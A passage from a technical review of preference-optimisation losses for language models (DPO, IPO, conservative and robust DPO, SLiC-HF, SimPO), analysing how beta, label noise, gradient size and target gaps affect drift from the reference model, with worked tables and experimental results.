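| GSM8K problems | Attempts | DPO, T = 1 (%) | DPO, T = 1.1 (%) | Ratio 1.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 |

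Variety reduces accuracy on a single attempt and helps only on hard problems with many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N = 128, raising p from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 47% to 72%, while cutting p from 30% to 20% on an easy problem barely changes it. Repetition also matters. At 128 attempts, 30–40% of DPO's final answers duplicated earlier ones, and the flatter policy produced 17% more distinct answers on GSM8K.

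Sampling DPO at T = 1.1 accounted for more than half of the gain on hard problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and the split loss did best on hard problems from MATH, a more difficult test. So the case for a separate entropy weight is stronger for open-ended writing than for mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, ratios above 1 also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy without lowering accuracy.

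On GSM8K, Omura and colleagues found that sharpening also helped with repeated attempts, but they did not separate the problems by difficulty. Slocum and colleagues also found that the sharper policy did better on easy and medium problems, so the two teams' results do not necessarily conflict. In coding, where many different programs can be correct, Omura and colleagues did better with a ratio of 1.1 once they allowed more than 100 attempts.

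Variety also matters for agents, which can fail if they know only one way to finish a task. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains on sets of alternative actions from the same point in a task. It still uses the DPO loss to favour successful actions over failed ones. Between two successful actions, the target odds are the reference model's odds raised to a power, 0.5 by default, so odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. This flattens only the choice between successful actions, whereas a global entropy weight also flattens the choice between good and bad answers. In two text-based game environments and a simulated online shop, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more tasks than one trained with DPO, and in more distinct ways.

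### Which pairs the split loss emphasises

In *Continued musing on DPO*, Cho arrives at the same two-weight loss by starting from a different problem. Two reference models can rank all answers identically but differ in confidence, with one model's probabilities equal to the other's raised to some power. If only the ranking matters, training should end in much the same place with either model. It doesn't with a single β, because cancelling the difference in confidence requires a separate weight on the reference model.

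That weight also changes which pairs contribute most to training. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so the quantity inside the logistic function is (α − β) times the reference model's log-odds for the pair. In DPO this quantity is zero, and the loss scales every pair's gradient by the same factor. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a pair that the reference model ranks correctly, with log-odds of 10, starts at +1, and a pair that it misranks, with log-odds of −10, starts at −1. The scaling factor for the misranked pair is then 2.7 times as large. If α is below β, the order reverses, and training concentrates on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly.

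Cho concludes that even ordinary DPO learns mainly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. But he derives this from a hinge loss, which is zero once a pair reaches its target. DPO's logistic loss starts at log 2 for every pair, so his conclusion applies better to a loss with a large reference weight than to DPO.

### Label noise

A second quantity inside β comes from the judges. The Bradley–Terry model as used so far turns a reward difference of 1 into a preference of 73%. Less consistent judges would produce a preference closer to 50% from the same difference. Kruzhilov adds a noise scale s to allow for this and writes λ for the KL weight in the RLHF objective:

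$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_w - r_l}{s}\right) = \sigma\left(\frac{\lambda}{s}\, h\right)$$

The second step starts from the optimal policy's gap, which is the reward difference divided by λ. Comparing this with the DPO loss shows that β = λ/s. The usual derivation sets s = 1, so β looks like the KL weight alone. The preference data can't determine λ and s separately, because a KL weight of 0.1 with s = 1 produces the same loss as a KL weight of 0.5 with s = 5.

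This matters when a developer moves to a new dataset. Suppose judges prefer one answer 80% of the time. At β = 0.1, the gap that fits this preference is log 4 divided by 0.1, or 13.9. If a second group of judges has the same tastes but twice the noise, the preference drops to 67% and the fitted gap to 6.9. The developer then has to halve β for the second dataset to get the same policy from both. Differences in noise may therefore be one reason the settings that Mahadik and colleagues tuned on one dataset did badly on another.

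### Step size and the point where training stalls

The third effect comes from the gradient. Differentiating −log σ(βh) with respect to the gap gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)$$

β appears twice. Inside the logistic function it determines how quickly the push fades as the gap grows, and in front it multiplies the whole push. The table gives the size of the push for two values of β.

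| Gap h | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.0027 |

The larger β gives a gradient ten times as large at first, but that gradient has nearly vanished by a gap of 50, where the smaller β still gives three quarters of its initial gradient. Kruzhilov confirmed the factor of β in the gradient by taking measurements at the start of training. Across a twentyfold range of β, the ratio of gradient size to β stayed constant to within about 2%. Replacing the logistic function with another model of the judges' noise, such as a normal distribution, does not remove this factor.

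Real training runs don't continue until the gradient is exactly zero. Kruzhilov models this with a threshold τ, the size of gradient below which random fluctuations and the end of the run prevent further progress. (This τ has nothing to do with the τ that stands for β in the IPO paper.) Training on a pair stalls when βσ(−βh) = τ. Writing out the logistic function gives $1 + e^{\beta h} = \beta/\tau$, and hence the gap at which training stalls:

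$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The push is never greater than its starting value of β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the push starts at or below the threshold and the policy should not move. When β is far above 2τ, the factor 1/β dominates and the stopping gap shrinks again. With v = β/τ − 1, the stopping gap is log v divided by τ(1 + v), which is largest where log v = 1 + 1/v. This gives v ≈ 3.6, so the gap peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ.

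To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on human preference data with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), using the same learning rate at every β.

| β | KL per token | Mean gap on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 15 |

As β decreases, drift rises and then falls, as the formula implies. The run at β = 0.002 drifted more than twice as far as the run at 0.001, so lowering β does not always increase drift from the reference model. A peak near 0.00275 implies a τ of about 0.0006. With that τ, the formula predicts no drift below β = 0.0012, but the runs at 0.0005 and 0.001 did drift, so the lower boundary is gradual. Because τ was estimated from the same sweep, the good fit elsewhere shows that the formula has the right shape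 but does not test it on new data.

The values of β that most developers use for standard DPO lie to the right of this peak, where raising β does reduce drift. But the peak can move. A lower learning rate raises τ, because each step makes less progress against the same random fluctuations, and a higher τ moves the peak towards larger β.

### Equal losses, different models

The first training step is proportional to the learning rate times β, so halving one and doubling the other leaves that step unchanged, but the two runs can still differ greatly. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled comparisons, with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and then with β = 0.02 and half that learning rate, averaging each result over four seeds.

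| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length (%) | 48.6 | 62.4 |
| IFEval, strict, by prompt (%) | 78.2 | 79.8 |

The losses are almost identical, but one policy has drifted about three times as far, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test judged by a language model, is about 14 points lower. The runs differ in both β and learning rate, so the difference can't be attributed to either alone. The experiment does show that the loss would give a developer no reason to prefer either model.

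The pattern held in two further comparisons. The KL ratios were about 10 on the first dataset and between 6 and 8 for a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model. In a fourth comparison, which used noisier dialogue data, the loss curves stayed visibly apart, so keeping the product of β and the learning rate the same does not guarantee the same losses.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting value log 2 from the loss and divide by β:

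$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{-\log \sigma(\beta h) - \log 2}{\beta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rescaled}}}{\partial h} = -\sigma(-\beta h)$$

Rescaling leaves the best policy for any given β unchanged. The initial push is now 1/2 for every β, and the stopping gap becomes (1/β) log((1 − τ)/τ), which always shrinks as β grows. The loss curves also become informative. For a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback pair, the rescaled training losses ended at −17.5 and −9.0. As β approaches zero, the rescaled loss approaches the straight line −h/2, so training keeps increasing every gap without limit. Kruzhilov found training less stable in that limit.

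Rescaling the loss keeps a search over β from also changing the effective learning rate. It does not produce a better model by itself. Under SGD it is the same as multiplying the learning rate of standard DPO by 1/β, and over eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates, the length-adjusted win rates were 54.7% for the standard loss and 55.5% for the rescaled one, a difference well within chance.

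How often that side effect occurs depends on the optimiser. Most developers use AdamW rather than SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient size, so a factor that multiplies every gradient cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation holds for β between 0.01 and 0.2 and fails only at around 0.00001 or below, where AdamW runs stayed close to the reference model. The experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The rise and fall of drift with β is therefore well supported for SGD but unlikely in a typical AdamW run at β = 0.1. The dependence on label noise remains under either optimiser.

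### Why sources disagree about the direction of β

The two factors in the gradient explain why descriptions of β conflict. Hugging Face's documentation associates a high β with staying close to the reference model. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead says that larger values enforce "stronger updates" and that smaller ones anchor the policy more tightly. *The Viscosity of Logic* similarly treats a large β as strong pressure from the data.

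The first description concerns the end of training. Fitting a given preference requires a gap inversely proportional to β, so the policy has to move less when β is high. The second concerns the start of training, when each pair's gradient has a weight of β/2. Under SGD with a short run or a very small β, this initial weight also determines how far the policy moves, and a larger β then means more drift. With AdamW and one β for the whole dataset, the factor of β in front of the gradient cancels, and the documentation's description is the better guide.

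He and colleagues have a better reason for their wording than that comparison suggests, because they give each pair its own β, between 0.03 and 0.3, and AdamW cannot cancel differences between pairs in the same run. At first, a pair at 0.3 pushes ten times as hard as a pair at 0.03, so it has more influence on the early updates. This advantage is gone once both gaps reach about 10, and at a gap of 20 the pair with the smaller β pushes about 14 times as hard. Describing a small β as tight anchoring is therefore accurate only early in training.

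## The case for an upper limit on the gap

Raising β can limit drift only if the loss is minimised at a finite gap, which β can then shrink. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that typical preference data provide no such minimum. They attribute the problem to the form of DPO's loss, and their remedy is a loss with a finite target gap.

### When every label agrees

Suppose a share p of judges prefers the first of two answers. Averaged over the judges, the DPO loss for that pair is

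$$-p \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the loss is lowest when βh equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1−p)).

| Share preferring the winner | Best βh | Best gap at β = 0.1 | Best gap at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 4.1 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1.39 |
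| 99% | 4.60 | 46 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 69 | 6.91 |
| 100% | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

β rescales every row except the last. When all the judges agree, the loss is −log σ(βh), which keeps falling as the gap widens. Its optimum gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however large β is and however likely the reference model considered that answer. In terms of the original objective, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward difference to explain a preference of 100%, and an infinite reward outweighs any finite charge for drift.

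The log-odds also distort preferences that are nearly unanimous. Moving a preference from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, as does moving one from 99% to 99.3%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that the second improvement deserves the same incentive as the first.

Few preferences are unanimous, but a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. If 80% of judges would choose the better answer, a single judge's label still records either 100% or 0%. Adding labels helps slowly. Three independent judges would still all choose the better answer 51% of the time, and five would do so 33% of the time. Single labels are also often wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found incorrect or ambiguous preferences in 20–40% of the data, from both human and AI judges.

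The argument is exact only if the policy can fit every pair at once. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on two similar pairs with opposite labels pushes those parameters in opposing directions, which can keep both gaps finite. This effect weakens as the model gets larger relative to the dataset.

### What a separate reward model adds

RLHF starts from the same labels and fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model underfits. Regularisation and limited training keep its scores finite. Suppose it scores the winner 3 points above the loser. The best gap for the reinforcement learning stage is then 3/β, which is 30 at β = 0.1 and 3 at β = 1, so β again controls drift. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The theorem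 that DPO and RLHF share an optimum doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and later evidence is mixed. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) brings the reward model back by training the policy to reproduce its reward differences. It performed about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. But in *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) found that DPO did better than PPO with a separate reward model when they flipped 40% of the labels in a film-review task. Mean reward was 0.99 with clean data and fell to 0.88 for DPO and 0.78 for PPO.

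### Deriving identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues begin with an objective in which a function Ψ turns the probability of winning a comparison into a reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi(P(y \succ y'))\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that supplied the answers in the dataset, and τ is the paper's symbol for the temperature. If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′) under the Bradley–Terry model, and the objective becomes that of RLHF and DPO. The log-odds have no upper bound, so the reward can far outweigh the KL penalty.

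IPO uses the simplest bounded alternative, Ψ(q) = q. An answer's reward is now its average win rate against answers from μ, written $\bar p(y)$. The rest of the RLHF objective stays the same, so the formula for the optimal policy carries over:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\bar p(y)/\tau}, \qquad h^*(y, y') = \frac{\bar p(y) - \bar p(y')}{\tau}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the gap at the optimum cannot exceed 1/τ. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this bound as the reason IPO avoids DPO's over-optimisation.

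One could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between its gap and this ideal gap, but nobody knows the average win rates. The dataset holds only individual labels. Let I be 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. IPO replaces the difference in win rates with this label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \mu}\left[\left(h(y, y') - \frac{I(y, y')}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

For a single pair the substitution looks wrong, since I is never negative and the difference in win rates can be. It works on average because the gap splits into one term per answer, h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′), where a is the log of π/π_ref. Expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both the policy and the preferences, and it comes out the same either way:

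$$\mathbb{E}[h \cdot I] = \mathbb{E}\big[a(y)\,(2\bar p(y) - 1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[h \cdot (\bar p(y) - \bar p(y'))\big]$$

The first equality comes from averaging each answer's labels over its opponents. The second holds because the mean win rate over μ is one half. Both require the two answers in a pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution, which isn't true if the dataset always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

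Each labelled pair can enter this loss in two orders. With the winner first, I is 1 and the squared error is (h − 1/τ)². With the loser first, the gap changes sign, I is 0 and the squared error is h². Averaging the two and completing the square gives the IPO loss, up to a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The loss widens the gap until it reaches the target of 1/(2τ), halfway between 0 and 1/τ, and narrows the gap if it exceeds that target.

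### Why τ is still a temperature

Although τ now sets a target, it still divides the reward in the optimal policy and determines how much reward each unit of KL divergence must add to be worthwhile. The unit of reward, however, has changed. At τ = 0.1, a unit of divergence must raise the average win rate by 10 percentage points, compared with the 2.5 points calculated earlier for DPO at β = 0.1. Near an even preference, the same coefficient therefore penalises divergence about four times as heavily in IPO as in DPO.

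Sources also scale the loss differently. The scaling does not move the minimum, but it changes the size of the first step, as β does in DPO.

| Source | Loss | Push at h = 0 | Push at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, preprint | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/τ | 10 |
| Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, published version | τ(h − 1/(2τ))² | 1 | 1 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | (τh − 1/2)² | τ | 0.1 |

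Under plain gradient descent, the first step of the preprint's version is a hundred times as large as the first step of Chowdhury and colleagues' version. AdamW largely cancels such differences.

Answer length causes a more serious problem. The derivation uses the probabilities of whole answers, so log-probabilities should be summed over tokens, but Hugging Face's library averages them for IPO. With the library's temperature setting at 0.1, the target gap of 5 then applies per token. For two answers of 300 tokens each, that is a summed gap of 1,500, which is too large to limit much.

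### Two answers, and more than two

The simplest case has two answers, and the first always beats the second. The reference model and μ both give each answer a probability of one half. Half of the first answer's opponents are copies of itself, which count as even matches, so its average win rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. The second answer's average win rate is 0.25. The difference of 0.5 gives a gap of 0.5/τ, so the first answer's probability becomes σ(0.5/τ).

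| Temperature | IPO gap | Winner's probability, IPO | Winner's probability, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1 |

A high temperature now keeps the policy near the reference model even when every label agrees.

IPO also reduces the error from having only one label, though it doesn't remove it. With two answers and a true preference of p for the better one, IPO's best gap is (p − 0.5)/τ. For p = 80%, that is 0.3/τ, but a single label in favour of the better answer raises it to 0.5/τ, which is two thirds too large. The same label raises DPO's best gap from 1.39/β to infinity. If the single label comes from one of the 20% of judges who prefer the other answer, both losses train the model to favour the wrong answer, but only IPO limits the size of the gap.

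With more than two answers, IPO's target is not a strict ceiling on the gap for each pair. If a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, IPO sets a target of 1/(2τ) for all three pairs. But the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two, so the policy can't meet all three targets. The best compromise has gaps of 1/(3τ) for the neighbouring pairs and 2/(3τ) for a over c, which exceeds the target by a third.

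This compromise ranks answers by average win rate, which *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) proves is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's score therefore depends on its opponents, and adding weak answers to the dataset favours whichever answers beat them most reliably. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO's explicit optimum to separate this sampling effect from the effect of the reference model. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead draw the opponents from the current policy. Training then settles at a Nash equilibrium, where the policy is the best reply to itself given the KL penalty.

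### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested their argument on bandits, problems with no prompt in which the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions. The first bandit had three actions, a, b and c, with one adjustable number for each. They trained the policy with the Adam optimiser for 18,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.01 and with ten random seeds.

The first dataset contained three comparisons, in which a beat both b and c, and b beat c. DPO put all the probability on a at every temperature. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when τ was large. Solving IPO's loss by hand for τ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.45 for a, 0.32 for b and 0.23 for c.

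The second dataset, D3, was meant to show what happens to an action that never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced its probability to zero at every temperature, while under IPO the reduction depended on τ. However, the dataset as printed can't produce this result. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give it as {(a, b), (b, a)} in both the November 2023 preprint and the published version, so a and b each beat the other once and c never appears. The DPO loss is then

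$$-\log \sigma(\tau h) - \log \sigma(-\tau h)$$

where h is the gap between a and b. This is lowest at h = 0 and doesn't depend on c, so a policy that starts out uniform has no reason to exclude c. The same is true of IPO.

A missing comparison may explain the discrepancy. If b also beat c once, DPO would push c's probability to zero, and IPO would place c at a gap of 1/(2τ) below the other two. The accompanying text partly supports this reading, since it describes only the pair (a, c) as unobserved, but it also counts only two preferences. The general claim about actions that never win follows from the shape of the loss and doesn't depend on D3.

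The published version adds a case with four actions. Each row below gives the probabilities that one action beats each of the others, and the last column gives that action's average.

| Action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
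| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The first three actions form a cycle, in which 1 usually beats 2, 2 usually beats 3, and 3 usually beats 1. Such non-transitive preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4, which usually beats every other action. DPO favoured action 1, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to its 99% win rate over action 2.

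That explanation doesn't hold if every pair appears equally often. At DPO's optimum, the fitted rewards must predict each action's actual number of wins. An action with a higher reward has more predicted wins, so the rewards follow the same order as the averages in the table, and DPO should also favour action 4. None of these preferences is unanimous, so a high enough temperature should also bring DPO back towards the uniform policy, but the experiment did not find this. A small sample of labels in which one action happened to win every time could explain both results.

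The most convincing experiment used 1,000 actions. The judges were indifferent between them, so the ideal policy was uniform, but the dataset held only 1,000 random comparisons. By chance, about 230 actions would appear without ever winning, and about 230 without ever losing. At low temperatures neither method recovered the uniform policy, and DPO pushed some losing actions to probabilities around $e^{-57}$, compared with $e^{-6.9}$ under the uniform policy. As the temperature rose, IPO came close to the uniform policy but DPO did not. In a version with 100 actions, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of comparisons grew, but IPO needed only a fraction as many.

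These experiments support the argument about sparse labels, but each action had its own parameter, so nothing learned about one comparison carried over to similar ones. Separate tests are needed to find out whether language models overfit in the same way. IPO also constrains only the probability ratios between labelled answers, so if the dataset omits an answer, infinitely many policies reach the same minimum.

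### Conservative DPO

It is also possible to get a finite gap while keeping DPO's logistic loss. Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and gives the reversed label that much weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon \log\sigma(-\beta h)$$

This is label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers. Differentiating gives a push of β(σ(−βh) − ε). As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, the weight is DPO's own weight minus ε, so it reaches zero at a finite gap:

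$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

| Assumed error rate ε | Best βh | Best gap at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | ∞ | ∞ |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

With ε = 0.2, a single label has the same effect as a panel of judges that splits 80 to 20. Hugging Face's library sets ε to 0 by default, so runs that keep the default have no finite target for the gap.

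For a single pair, IPO and conservative DPO have the same target at equal temperatures if log((1−ε)/ε) = 0.5, which means ε = 0.38. IPO is therefore about as cautious as conservative DPO would be if it assumed that 38% of labels were wrong, which is near the top of the range that *ROPO* reports. Once the gap passes the target, IPO's gradient pulls it back in proportion to the overshoot, while the size of conservative DPO's gradient never exceeds βε.

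Chowdhury and colleagues object that smoothing biases the estimated preferences. Suppose judges truly prefer an answer 90% of the time, but recording errors flip 20% of the labels, so the observed preference is 74%. Given enough labels, DPO fits 74%, while conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 fits 64%, which is even further from the true 90%. Smoothing is therefore a poor correction for random errors when similar comparisons recur often enough to average them out. It helps when a comparison has only one label, which DPO would otherwise treat as certain.

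Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta h)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label flips at rate ε, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. But its gradient weight is DPO's plus ε/(1−2ε), so the weight never falls to zero and the gap on any one pair has no limit. In the film-review task with 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO.

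This result counts against the idea that a finite gap is the main protection against wrong labels, but the setting favoured robust DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues used only pairs whose rewards clearly differed and flipped the labels at random. They also scored the text only for positive sentiment, so the test would miss other damage from drift. Conservative DPO was at least steadier than DPO, staying between 0.82 and 0.84 at every checkpoint while DPO ranged from 0.72 to 0.93.

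*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises a related objection. In its toy example, conservative DPO matched the preference data accurately but produced a policy whose most likely output had a low reward. The paper replaces the fixed ε with an estimate of how strongly judges prefer each answer.

### Early stopping and close calls

No training run reaches an infinite gap, so developers can also limit the gap by stopping early. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) also notes that DPO's gradient vanishes at large gaps, so the gap on an isolated pair soon grows very slowly. Under plain gradient descent, each further increase of 1 in βh multiplies the total number of steps needed by about 2.7. The infinite optimum may therefore matter little in a run that passes over the data once. The bandit experiments could not show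 this, because 18,000 steps with Adam is a long run for a policy with three parameters.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping limits overfitting. However, the same stopping point applies to every pair. Easy pairs may already have very wide gaps while the policy still misorders hard ones, so stopping early enough to limit the easy pairs' gaps leaves the hard pairs undertrained. The gap at the stopping point also depends on the learning rate and the optimiser, whereas a developer can calculate IPO's target gap in advance. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse noisy training after a finite number of steps for both DPO and IPO, because they consider this closer to practice than assuming convergence.

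*Margin Adaptive DPO* criticises IPO for regularising every pair in the same way. With a single label per pair, a 55% preference and a 99% preference both get a target gap of 1/(2τ). If the policy generalises across many similar comparisons, the labels average out and the best gaps are 0.05/τ and 0.49/τ, but the distinction is lost if it memorises individual pairs. At τ = 0.1, IPO also pulls a pair with a gap of 10 back towards 5 as strongly as it pushes an untrained pair up from 0, even if the larger gap reflects an obvious difference in quality.

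Sometimes the judges really are unanimous, for instance when only one of the two answers to a sum is right. In the two-answer case at τ = 1, IPO would still give the wrong answer a probability of 38%. Lowering τ to 0.1 reduces this to 0.7% but also makes the target for every doubtful label ten times as large. Setting a separate target for each pair would avoid this compromise, provided the developer can tell which preferences are clear.

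## The case for a minimum gap

IPO's target is an upper limit, because the loss pulls the gap back once it passes the target. Other losses use the target as a minimum, so training eases off only once the preferred answer leads by that amount. The idea comes from classification, where separating the training examples by a wide margin often reduces mistakes on new ones. Meng and colleagues apply it to preference training by treating the preferred and dispreferred answers as two classes. The analogy is loose, since their evidence comes from classifiers that start from random weights, and a language model has to write answers as well as rank them.

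### A push that stops at the target

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted an earlier method, sequence likelihood calibration, to human preferences. Their loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss. It falls at a constant rate until the preferred answer's log-probability leads by δ, and is zero from then on. It uses the policy's own log-odds and no reference model. In the sky example, the starting model already gives "blue" log-odds of 1.5 over "green", so with δ = 1 the hinge loss on that pair is already zero. DPO would still widen the gap, because it measures the gap relative to the reference model, and that relative gap starts at zero for every pair.

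The second term raises the probability of a known good answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$, such as a human-written summary. This keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory. Once the gap for a pair reaches δ, only the second term still acts on that pair.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues set δ to 1, which makes the preferred answer 2.7 times as probable as the other. They trained T5-Large in two ways to summarise Reddit posts. The first used 64,000 human comparisons directly. The second drew eight summaries per post from the model itself, and a separate ranking model put them in order. The ranking model placed T5-Large's summaries above human-written ones 45% of the time before this training, 83% after the first version and 86% after the second. The 86% may be inflated, because the ranking model had also labelled the second version's training pairs. In a test that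 gives better evidence, human raters chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best of four for 73% of 100 posts, and the human-written one for 13%.

In the direct version, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The 83% comes from a checkpoint chosen by the ranking model. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues suspect that the summaries grew because the model was trained on summaries written by other models. Meng and colleagues describe another possible cause. A long preferred answer has a low total log-probability, so a loss based on totals has to inflate the probability of long text to put that answer ahead. Because δ stayed at 1, these experiments don't show how much the minimum itself contributed.

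Later work adds the reference model back to the hinge loss. *Cal-DPO* (2024) writes the loss as max(0, 1 − βh), which sets the target gap at 1/β, and *AMaPO* (2025) also treats this loss as a hinge version of DPO. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family, in which the loss is a convex function of βh and its shape determines the regularisation. As βh increases, DPO's loss keeps falling, IPO's rises after the target, and the hinge loss stays at zero after the target.

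### Subtracting γ from a logistic loss

SimPO keeps the logistic curve but moves it sideways. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Meng and colleagues dropped the reference model because it plays no part when the finished model generates text. They averaged over tokens because common decoding methods rank candidate texts by average log-probability.

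The gradient on the pair has weight βσ(γ − m), where m is the preferred answer's lead in reward. The table compares this weight with that of a hinge loss on the same lead.

| Reward lead m | Logistic, γ = 0 | Logistic, γ = 1 | Hinge, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0 |

With γ = 1, the push at any lead equals the push that plain logistic loss gives at a lead one unit smaller. The push therefore weakens later, but it still falls towards zero and never changes sign, so γ sets no upper limit on the lead. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a study of how post-training makes models confidently wrong, describes the strong push as lasting until the lead in average log-probability reaches γ/β, but the push weakens smoothly through that point.

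The margin also changes the relative weight of each pair in training. Under plain logistic loss, a pair that is wrong by 4 gets about 55 times the weight of a pair that is right by 4. With γ = 1, the ratio is about 21. A minimum gap therefore shifts weight towards pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

### Scaling, shifting and limiting the gap

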